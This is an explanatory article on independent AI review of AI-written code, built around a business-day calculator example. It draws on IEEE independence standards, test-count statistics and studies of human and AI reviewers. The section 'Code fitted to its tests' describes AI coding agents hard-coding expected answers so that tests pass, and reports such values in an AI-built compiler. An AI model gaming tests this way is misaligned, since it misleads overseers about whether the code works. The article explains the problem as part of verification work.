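# Third-party AI review of AI-written software

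## What it means for an outside AI to review AI-written software

In third-party AI review, one AI system writes code and a separate AI system, under someone else's control, checks it for faults before anyone relies on it. The method grows out of peer review, in which programmers read each other's work. It attracts interest mainly because AI systems now write code faster than people can read it. On GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, more than one review in five already involves an AI agent, according to company figures that Osmani (2026) cites in *Agentic Code Review*. In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper with no new experiment, Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review what a coding agent writes. People would then step in only when the agents flag uncertainty or the change carries a high risk.

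The AI author is the system that writes the code, and the AI reviewer is the system that examines it. A reviewer is a third party if it did not write the software and does not answer to, or take money from, those who did. Few published experiments use a third-party reviewer. In most, the company behind the code also runs the reviewer, or the same model writes and reviews the code, so the results are only indirect evidence about third-party review.

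### A business-day calculator

One small program can carry most of the ideas. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from the company Anthropic, to produce thirty pieces of work, ten of them Python functions, and to plant five faults in each. Faults that an experimenter plants to see whether a reviewer finds them are called seeded faults. One of the functions counts business days in Korea, and to do that it has to skip weekends. Python's `weekday()` numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so the correct test for a weekend day is `weekday() >= 5`. The seeded fault turns the 5 into a 6. In a loop over dates, the result would look roughly like this:

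```python
if day.weekday() >= 6:   # true for Sunday only
    continue             # skip this day
count += 1               # Saturday ends up here
```

The program runs without reporting an error, but it counts six working days in an ordinary week, so a deadline of ten business days falls too early. Song rated the fault critical.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the answer with an expected one. Suppose a tester asks for the number of working days from Monday 7 to Friday 11 December 2026. The program correctly returns five, so the fault stays hidden. If the tester extends the range to Sunday 13 December, the program returns six, and the test fails provided the tester wrote down five as the expected answer.

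A reviewer reads the code and doesn't need to run it. It can notice that 6 means only Sunday, and report the line with a reason and a suggested fix. But it can also make the ordinary mistake of confusing the function used here with Python's `isoweekday()`, which numbers the days from 1 to 7. With `isoweekday()`, `>= 6` would be correct, so the reviewer would approve the line.

Whether code counts business days correctly depends on its specification, the statement of what the software must do. If the specification says "Monday to Friday, except public holidays", a line of code that counts Saturdays is wrong. The same line can be correct under a different specification. US Regulation Z, a federal rule on consumer credit, generally defines a business day as one on which the lender's offices are open to the public. For rescission, the borrower's right to cancel certain loans, it counts every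 calendar day except Sundays and the public holidays it lists, so a rescission calculator that skipped Saturdays would be wrong.

Specifications also change. Regulation Z refers to the list of federal holidays, and Congress added Juneteenth to that list in June 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). Any calculator with the old holidays hard-coded became wrong, even though its code had not changed.

### Specifications, oracles and two kinds of checking

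Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of research on language models as judges of program behaviour, define a specification as an explicit, auditable description of what a program should do. A written requirement qualifies, and so does a comment that documents a function. An instruction such as "decide whether this output is correct" does not, because it directs the checker without describing the program. A specification can also take the form of logic. For the calculator, with *a* and *b* as the first and last dates and *H* as the set of public holidays, it might be:

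count(*a*, *b*) = the number of dates *d* with *a* ≤ *d* ≤ *b*, weekday(*d*) ≤ 4 and *d* not in *H*.

The formula leaves no room for argument about Saturdays. It does leave open whether *H* is the right list.

An oracle is whatever supplies the right answer for a given input. For the calculator, a person with a calendar will do. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking, for any oracle, what you would cite to defend its verdict. Two tests of the calculator may both contain the line "expect 5", one because a programmer copied the company's rule and the other because a language model guessed. The tests look identical, but if somebody disputes the result, only the first can be defended by citing the rule. A third test might take its expected value,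 6, from the program's present output, and it would keep passing for as long as the fault remained.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a finished program meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need in the setting where they use it. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) describes the difference as "you built it right" against "you built the right thing". Suppose the specification itself had read "every day except Sundays and public holidays", and the office that ordered the calculator closes on Saturdays. The line with the 6 would pass verification but fail validation. An AI reviewer that receives only the code and the specification can verify the program, but it needs to know something about the office to validate it.

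### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a reviewer finds faults. Precision is the share of its reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of the real faults that it reports. If a function has five faults and a reviewer files four reports, three of them correct, the reviewer's precision is 3/4, or 75%, and its recall is 3/5, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into a score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In this example, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%.

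Neither precision nor recall means much alone. A reviewer that flagged every line of the program would have 100% recall but be useless, because somebody would still have to sort the real faults from the false alarms. One that reported only the most obvious of five faults would have perfect precision but 20% recall. When a reviewer's job is to guard a release, recall matters more, because a false alarm takes some of a programmer's time while a missed fault reaches users. Recall is also much harder to measure. Song could compute it only by treating the five planted faults in each piece of work as the full list, and ordinary software has no such list.

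### From inspection meetings to the pull request

Formal peer review of software dates from 1976, when Fagan described a procedure in use at IBM in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team of about four people (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester) inspected a design or a piece of code. After an overview, each member studied the material alone. At the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. The team left solutions for later. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. The moderator wrote a report within a day and later confirmed that the coder had resolved every item. If the repairs changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

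Fagan counted as an error anything that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected or specified result, including any departure from the specification. In a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, or 82% of the 46 per thousand found in total. Unit testing found the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. The 82% is a kind of recall figure, but it covers only one program and excludes any errors that nobody noticed.

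The procedure was labor-intensive, with one inspection of systems software taking four people a combined 90 to 100 hours or so. Over the following decades, as Monperrus recounts, companies and open-source projects converged on a lighter procedure, in which one or two colleagues read a small set of edits when it suits them and comment through a software tool. The usual form today is the pull request, in which a programmer submits a set of edits, called a change, and others comment on it before it is merged into the shared code. The purposes of review have also widened. Studies at Microsoft and Google, which Monperrus cites, describe it as a way to find defects, but also to enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its code is changing. An AI reviewer usually works at the pull request stage, where it receives the change and returns comments, an approval or a refusal.

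Fagan preferred that the moderator come from an unrelated project, to preserve objectivity. If one person had both designed and coded a program, he required another coder to join the team.

### Three kinds of independence

Where a software failure could kill people or lose a spacecraft, engineers handed the checking to a separate organisation, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA set up an IV&V programme in 1993, after recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster. The Council, in a chapter from the National Academies Press, calls independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V.

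The standard definition of independence comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. The 2004 edition of its standard 1012 divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005).

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools where they can. If they must share a tool with the developers, they test it first, in case an error in the tool hides an error in the software.
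- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation. They choose what to examine, by what methods and on what schedule, and they report their findings without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot starve an inconvenient analysis of money.

A newer edition appeared in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). NASA's 2022 standard uses the same three parts in nearly the same words.

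Independence comes in degrees. In what IEEE calls the classical form, a separate organisation does the checking and has all three kinds of independence in full. Regulations generally require this form for software whose failure could kill people or do great financial or social damage. In the internal form, the developer's own staff do the checking, preferably people who did not work on the program, and all three kinds of independence are weaker. An internal team has the advantage of knowing the system, but IEEE warns that it can overlook an error because it shares the assumptions or development environment that hid the error from the developers.

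These categories predate AI reviewers, but they carry over fairly well:

| Who reviews the code | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI author's own model | Little or none | None | None |
| Another AI that the same company runs | Depends on how far model, tools and instructions differ | Weak: the company picks what to submit and who sees the result | Weak: the company pays |
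| A third party | Full only if it uses a different model and its own tools | Full | Full, if the money comes from elsewhere |

A review is self-review if the same model wrote the work, even if the review happens in a new session. Song compared four kinds of self-review: a review in the original session, a second pass in that session, a review by a copy that saw only the original request and the finished work, and a review in a fresh session that saw only the work. Song found that a second look went better in a fresh session, without the earlier history, than in the original one.

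Some review arrangements are independent in some respects but not in others. An outside firm may sell AI review that runs on the same model that wrote the code. Even if the firm's management and funding are entirely separate, its reviewer may still confuse `weekday()` with `isoweekday()` whenever the author does. IEEE's rule on shared tools would require testing such a model before relying on it in both roles. A company may gain some technical independence by checking code from one vendor's model with another vendor's model, but it can still ignore the result. A review service that the developer hires, configures and can dismiss is outside the company but is not strictly a third party, since the developer pays for it.

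### The chain from specification to verdict

In the full arrangement, someone writes a specification, such as "count Monday to Friday, except Korean public holidays," and the AI author turns it into code. The AI reviewer receives the code, preferably with the specification, and compares the two. Its verdict may be a list of reported faults or a plain pass or fail. A person or an automatic rule then acts on the verdict by merging the change or sending it back, and somebody also has to check the reviewer's work.

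The Saturday fault could get through at any of these points. The specification might not mention Saturdays, leaving the reviewer to rely on its own assumption about which days are working days. The reviewer might share the author's mistake about how Python numbers the days of the week. It might report the fault correctly, but as the ninth of twelve items, and the programmer might have stopped reading after several false alarms. Or an automatic rule might merge the change because the tests passed, even though they all used ranges from Monday to Friday.

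The reviewer needs to be checked because a clean report could mean either that the code has no faults or that the reviewer missed them. One way to check is seeding, which means planting a known fault in the code. For example, an examiner changes a 5 to a 6 in the code of a working calculator and sees whether the reviewer reports the line. Missing the fault reveals a weakness, but finding it is only limited evidence that the reviewer is reliable, because planted faults may be easier to spot than those an AI author makes unprompted.

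## What human reading and testing can and cannot show

People judge a program by reading it, or by running it and looking at the results. Either is enough for the business-day calculator, which fits on one screen. Both get harder as programs grow. Readers run out of time and context, and testers need an enormous number of runs to rule out a rare fault.

### Code that people cannot follow

Some code is clear line by line but too long for anyone to read. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic used parallel AI agents to build a 100,000-line compiler for the C programming language in two weeks, for under $20,000. (De Moura created Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and so has a stake in the shortcomings of reading and testing.) A careful reviewer covers about 50 lines in ten minutes and keeps up that standard for roughly an hour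 a day, according to a 2010 handbook cited in Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*. At that rate, one person would need about 330 hours to read the compiler once, or well over a year of working days. Ten people could finish in about seven weeks, but each would know only a tenth of the program, and the agents could have rewritten it three times by then.

Other code is short enough to read, but nobody knows why it was written that way. Suppose the calculator treats 31 December as a holiday. A reader can see the rule but can't tell whether the client asked for it or the AI author copied it from another program. With a human author, the reader could ask, but a survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this works less well now. Of those who could compare, 49% said that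 since AI-assisted writing began they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. Yet 47% said that written descriptions lacked needed context less often than before, and 20% said more often. Written descriptions seem to be improving while authors' understanding of their changes gets worse. Researchers call a rationale that a team never worked out or wrote down "intent debt". One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that they repeatedly asked authors whether they had meant to include something, and often heard that they had not.

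A neural network has no lines of logic to read. A developer could train one on old calendars until it correctly labelled days as working or non-working. What it learned about Saturdays would be stored in thousands of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. There would be no day number, such as 5 or 6, to check, and a reader could go through every weight without learning how the network treats a Saturday. Researchers have tools for probing weights, but none lets them read a network the way they would read a program.

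If code is hard to review only because it is long, more or faster readers would help. If it is unexplained, reviewers need a record of what its author was asked to do and why. If the software includes a neural network with learned weights, reviewers can read the ordinary code around the network but have to rely largely on tests for the network itself.

### What human reviewers find

Even before AI, human review wasn't especially good at finding deep faults. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft and sorted 570 comments from the company's review tool by subject. Of the programmers, 44% said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing. But only 78 of the comments, or 14%, concerned defects. Of those, 65 were about logic errors, mostly simple ones such as a wrong condition in an `if` statement,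 while six concerned high-level problems and five concerned security. Comments about tidying the code were twice as common, at 29%. Reviewers do catch slips like the calculator's `>= 6`, but they would be less likely to point out that the whole program follows the wrong country's calendar.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), by another group at Microsoft, reported similar proportions. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned long-term maintenance. The post on Entropic Thoughts correctly objects that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. If reviews drew four comments each, they would still average 0.6 possible defects per review. Neither Microsoft study counted the faults that reviewers missed, so neither gives a recall figure.

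The older figures for recall are much higher. Fagan's inspectors at Aetna found 82% of the known errors in one program. The blog post *the best ways to find bugs in your code* cites figures from the researcher Capers Jones of 68% for the best single method and an average of 99% for four methods together. These figures describe formal procedures with several trained people and hours of preparation, so they don't apply to a colleague who looks through a pull request between other tasks.

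A review's usefulness depends heavily on how well the reviewer knows the code. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and 91% of the surveyed programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code. The share doubled to 67% by the third review of the same part and matched the project's long-term average by the fourth. Comments were also less useful on large changes, noticeably so from about 20 files upwards. If an AI rewrites a module faster than anyone can get to know it, reviewers' comments may never become more useful than a newcomer's.

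Reviewers also respond to things other than the code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three of the pieces contained two to four seeded faults each. Some engineers left no comment even on the faulty pieces, and partway through the researchers began to require at least one. The engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its label named a junior author instead of a very senior one. A label saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. The experiment measured ratings, not the share of faults found, and people may try harder when the code is going into their own product. Still, it suggests that a human reviewer's approval depends partly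 on who the reviewer thinks wrote the code.

Human review also keeps a team aware of changes, and the programmers in Bacchelli and Bird's study valued it for suggesting better solutions and for making sure that several people know each part of a program. It is less clear whether review reduces faults in released software. Monperrus notes that projects that review more of their code tend to have fewer defects after release, but adds that disciplined teams may simply do better on both. For code by AI agents, Monperrus calls the assurance from human review illusory, because people approve what looks right and passes its tests. The Microsoft studies don't support so strong a claim, but they do suggest that an ordinary approval was never strong evidence that a program has no serious faults. De Moura gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed private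 communications and survived two years of code review.

### Reviewers under load

Newman and colleagues give the fullest account of how reviewers are coping. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and then collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. All the participants worked at one large multinational software company, which the paper does not name; three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft. Only some respondents answered each question, and only those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared the present with earlier years.

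| What the reviewer experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| A less thorough review than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| An author who could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

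Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way people nearly always view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. Another said reviewers used to go easier on authors with a good record, but now had to read every change as if an intern had written it.

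Newman and colleagues tested whether AI review relieved reviewers' load by checking whether people who used it more had less trouble keeping up. None of their four measures of use and exposure showed this pattern. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not (a weak correlation of 0.16), probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, as some said in interviews. Yet 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Reviewers could still struggle to keep up if each review takes less time but there are many more of them. These findings all rely on developers' self-reports, so they cannot show whether more or fewer faults got through.

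A smaller survey had similar results. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so benefits from the result, paid for it. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review cycles had slowed for 38% since their organisations adopted AI and sped up for 25%.

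In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked whether the code ran and passed its tests. So a company can truthfully report that a person approved every change even when that person relied mainly on the tests.

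### How many clean tests are enough

Testing doesn't require anyone to understand the code, so it works even on learned weights. But tests cover only the inputs that the tester tries. To draw conclusions about other inputs, testers usually treat their tests as a random sample of future use.

Let *p* be the probability that the program fails on one randomly chosen input. It handles one input correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* inputs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now suppose a tester wants to rule out a failure probability of *p* or more with confidence *C*. The tester needs enough runs that so faulty a program would be unlikely to pass them all:

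(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), a negative number that reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability *p* is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests, all of which must pass. That number is ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or −2.9957 / −0.000100005. At 95% confidence, the number of tests is always close to 3/*p* when *p* is small, so showing a failure probability ten times lower requires about ten times as many tests.

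That number is manageable for a small program on an ordinary computer. Targets are far stricter for software that can kill people. One of the most quoted, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If each hour of operation counts as one test, the formula requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. This target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

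The formula holds only under certain conditions:

- The tests are a random sample of the inputs that the program will meet in use. If a tester of the faulty calculator tries only ranges from Monday to Friday, all 29,956 tests will pass.
- The failure probability stays the same from one run to the next, and the runs don't affect each other.
- The tester recognises every wrong answer.
- Nobody changes the program, and nobody has fitted it to the tests.

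Confidence of 95% means that a program as bad as the stated limit would pass all the tests only one time in twenty, not that the program has a 95% probability of being good enough. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate the probability of future success directly. Their method needs a starting belief about the program. For an observer who begins with none, they derive that a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure has a probability of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without one. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. For a 95% chance, it would first need to run for 19,000 hours without a failure.

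A stronger starting belief reduces the testing needed, but it requires evidence, such as the record of whoever built the program. Littlewood and Strigini show that after *n* successes in *n* earlier projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%. An AI author could accumulate a much longer record than any human team, and 998 successes would give 99.9%. But somebody would have to confirm that each earlier program met the requirement, and the new program would have to resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

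Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. The most frequent faults show up first, so later fixes take longer to reach and improve the program less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, a statistical model estimated the average time to the next failure after each repair. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimate grew slightly less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Strictly, each change produces a different program and the count of clean tests starts again, which matters a good deal when an AI author revises its code several times a day.

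Reliability figures still have some use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 runs, but usually not a claim of one in a billion hours, unless the testers can run those hours very cheaply.

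### Running many copies at once

Testers can shorten the 340,000-year wait by running copies of the program side by side, but Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this would not make testing practical. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. They also thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, since each was an expensive fault-tolerant machine.

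Software in a simulator needs no special machine, so the number of copies can be far larger. For the 3 billion clean hours, the arithmetic is:

| Copies running at once | Calendar time |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 340,000 years |
| 100 | about 3,400 years |
| 10,000 | about 34 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 4 months |

Running a million copies at an assumed cent per copy per hour would cost $30 million. That is a lot to spend on testing a calculator's software, though perhaps not an airliner's. A simulator that ran faster than real time would reduce the cost.

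Programs that people use only occasionally gain the most from testing. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated how much less testing the same target needs when inputs arrive less often and each test takes a tenth of a second. At one input a day, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They called such figures optimistic because slow systems usually also take longer to process each input. The calculator doesn't, and it is small enough that a tester can try every input instead of a sample. Fifty years contain about 18,000 dates and 167 million possible ranges, all of which a computer could test.

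For larger programs, extra copies can't make up for a mistake in the simulation. If the people who built the simulator never thought of a failing sensor or a leap second, a million copies will run without one. The copies also aren't equivalent to one long run. A fault that appears only after 5,000 hours of continuous operation, perhaps because a counter overflows, would never show in a million runs of 3,000 hours each. Those runs would total 3 billion hours without a failure, but the assumption of a constant failure probability would be false. Butler and Finelli note that if the probability does vary with time, testers have to estimate it separately at each point in the mission, which takes even more testing.

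### Knowing the right answer

The oracle problem applies to every one of these runs, because someone has to know whether the output is correct. Butler and Finelli observe that judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it. A person with a calendar who spent one minute checking each of the calculator's 29,956 answers would need about 500 hours, and checking 167 million by hand would be infeasible.

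If an imperfect oracle detects a random share *d* of the wrong answers, a test reveals a failure with probability *pd* instead of *p*, and the required number of tests grows by a factor of about 1/*d*. An oracle that detects half the wrong answers doubles the requirement to about 60,000 tests. But oracles don't usually miss faults at random. An oracle that also counts Saturday as a working day will never flag the Saturday fault, however many tests the tester runs.

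Testers can avoid working out each answer by hand. De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and comparing the fast one with it. For the calculator, the slow program could count the days in a printed list of working days. Testers can also check properties that every correct answer must have. For example, splitting a range in two should not change the total number of business days. The faulty calculator passes that check because it counts Saturdays consistently, but it fails a check that no seven consecutive days contain more than five business days. A calculator that skipped Sundays and Mondays would also be wrong, yet it would pass both checks.

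It matters who decides what result a test should expect, because an AI that writes both the code and the tests can put the same misunderstanding in both. Passing tests would then show only that the AI had been consistent. De Moura observes that testing finds nothing when tests and code share the same wrong assumptions.

### Code fitted to its tests

An AI author may also know the tests in advance. It typically works in a loop, in which it edits the code, runs the tests and edits again until they pass. If it can see the expected answers, the shortest way to pass may be to write them into the program. Suppose the calculator has one test that includes a weekend, from 7 to 13 December 2026. The author could leave the Saturday fault in place and add:

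```python
if (start, end) == (date(2026, 12, 7), date(2026, 12, 13)):
    return 5             # the answer the test expects
```

The test now passes, but the code is still wrong for all other weekends. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the loop selects only for code that passes. De Moura reports that Anthropic's C compiler contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. The compiler can also build a bootable Linux kernel and large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, so it does much more than repeat stored answers, but its test results make it look more reliable than it is.

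The formula for *n* does not hold here because it assumes that a program with failure probability *p* passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the author has fitted the code to those tests, the program is certain to pass them whatever *p* is, so 30,000 known tests give the tester no more information than one.

A person who read the two lines above would reject them at once, but in a 100,000-line program, perhaps nobody would reach them. Testers can instead choose new inputs after the author has finished. De Moura thinks that randomly generated tests would probably catch the compiler's hard-coded values, but warns that a sufficiently adversarial system can fit its code to any fixed testing strategy. A formal proof covers all inputs, so it leaves no sample to fit. Hidden tests also gradually become known if the tester reports each failure and the author repairs exactly that case.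 The tester then needs new inputs and the right answer for each.

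## How an AI reviewer examines code and how often it is right

An AI reviewer can read a program and run it, and it reads far faster than a person. Its usefulness depends on its recall and precision.

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an AI reviewer that the company trained for Codex, its coding agent. All the evidence comes from OpenAI, which built the reviewer, ran it and judged the results. The same underlying model both writes and reviews the code.

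The company had previously built a simpler reviewer, CriticGPT, which read a user's question and ChatGPT's answer and commented on the code in the answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it mostly on faults that paid contractors had planted (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It caught more planted faults than contractors who reviewed the same kind of code, but it also reported more faults that didn't exist. The Codex reviewer works on whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a project.

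### One review, step by step

Suppose an AI author submits the business-day calculator with the faulty line `weekday() >= 6`. The reviewer starts with the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes, and the author's description of the change. Many earlier tools read only these, which is the fastest way to review but doesn't show how the change affects the rest of the program. The Codex reviewer can also open other files. It might look up which programs call the calculator and find that one of them sets legal deadlines.

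Some products collect this background in advance. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeRabbit's reviewer copies the repository, maps how its parts depend on each other, runs more than 25 conventional checking tools, and looks up past issues and lessons from earlier reviews. The language model receives all of this along with the change.

Next, the reviewer forms a hypothesis about a fault. A useful hypothesis is specific enough for a test to disprove, such as "this line skips only Sundays, so Saturdays count as business days". A note like "check the weekend handling" is too vague to test.

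If the reviewer can run code, it can then try an input that should give a wrong answer if its hypothesis is right, such as a date range that includes a Saturday. Running the code can also show that suspected code is correct. If the line had read `>= 5` and the reviewer had misremembered how Python numbers the days, the program would have left the Saturday out, and the reviewer could have dropped its suspicion.

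After testing its hypotheses, the reviewer drops those that are doubtful or trivial and ranks the rest by severity. A separate model can help with this filtering. Lin and colleagues trained small language models on developers' past replies to CodeRabbit, and the best of them predicted, with an F1 score of 76%, which comments developers would reject. Finally, the reviewer attaches each remaining finding to a line of code, with an explanation and often a suggested fix.

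*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded the steps that ten models took while reviewing code changes. Reading and searching files made up 75% of the steps, and running code only 8%. Half of the reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended by step 17, while half of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ended by step 35. Opus 5 also ran code somewhat more often, which sometimes helped. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code. It found a fault that other models missed: the code could extract an identifier from only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

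In the same experiments, most failures came after the reviewer had opened the file containing the fault. It opened that file in 95.6% of runs and reported something about it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the fault in only 56.2%. Misleading descriptions caused some of the errors. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the author's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved the change. In the calculator, a comment reading "skip weekends" above `>= 6` could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

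### When a finding is worth reporting

A reviewer can nearly always find something to say. OpenAI's rule is to report a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let *P* be the probability that the finding is correct, *S* the cost that the programmer avoids by fixing the fault now, *V* the cost of checking the report and *F* the extra damage from a false alarm. Reporting pays if

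*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F* > 0

which rearranges to

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose a fault would waste 10 hours, checking the report takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour, perhaps because the programmer starts to "repair" code that works. Then reporting saves time on average if *P* is above 1.5/11, or about 14%. For a fault that would waste only 1 hour, the threshold is 1.5/2, or 75%. A fault that would waste half an hour or less is never worth reporting, since checking the report takes at least that long.

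The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls dismissing some of the reviewer's comments and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right. If checking takes an hour instead of half an hour, the threshold for the 10-hour fault rises to 18%, and the 1-hour fault is no longer worth reporting. The reviewer's confidence also has to match how often it is right. If it is 90% confident in findings that are correct half the time, it will report many that it should have dropped.

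OpenAI accepted lower recall in return for higher precision, arguing that programmers stop using a noisy tool. Users can shift the balance through written instructions, from "only the most critical issues" to "as many findings as possible". The best setting depends on whose lost time goes into the formula. A missed fault in an unfinished feature may take up an hour of the programmer's time. If the reviewer guards a release, a missed fault could take up 1,000 hours of users' time, and the threshold falls to 0.15%, so the reviewer should report almost any suspicion. But the formula treats each report separately. If hundreds of weak reports lead programmers to stop reading, false alarms also cause them to overlook real faults, and *F* is much higher than an hour.

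### Reviewers used in training

AI developers also use automatic reviewers when training models to write code. The reviewer scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. Nobody reads the individual reports, so *V* and *F* in the formula are close to zero, and so is the threshold. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tune these reviewers to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept more false alarms. A training reviewer can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer wanted. A deployed reviewer has to work from incomplete specifications, and each false alarm makes users trust it less.

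Using one reviewer for both jobs could harm both. A model trained to satisfy an oversensitive reviewer may write overcautious code, such as unnecessary checks around every line of the calculator. For this reason, OpenAI treats the deployed reviewer as a separate task in training.

### Why finding a fault can be cheaper than avoiding it

The author of a working-day calculator has to handle weekends, holidays and both ends of the date range correctly, but a reviewer can show that the calculator is wrong by finding one range that gives a wrong answer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that reviewing can therefore take much less computing than writing. This advantage applies only to finding a fault, because showing that a program has none can be harder than writing it.

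The researchers limited how much text the reviewer could generate while reasoning, then counted how many known faults in OpenAI's own code it still found. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the severe faults. But it found fewer in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on AI-written code as the limit tightened. This may be because an AI author has already removed the faults that such a model can notice with little reasoning.

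The known faults came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people then confirmed. The test therefore left out faults that neither the earlier reviewer nor the people checking it could see. The results show how recall changes with the budget, but they probably overstate the share of all faults that the tested reviewer would find.

In everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The seven-point gap is small, but it is in the same direction as the result of the budget experiment. The comments on AI-written code may have been less accurate, or people may have been less willing to revise code they hadn't written.

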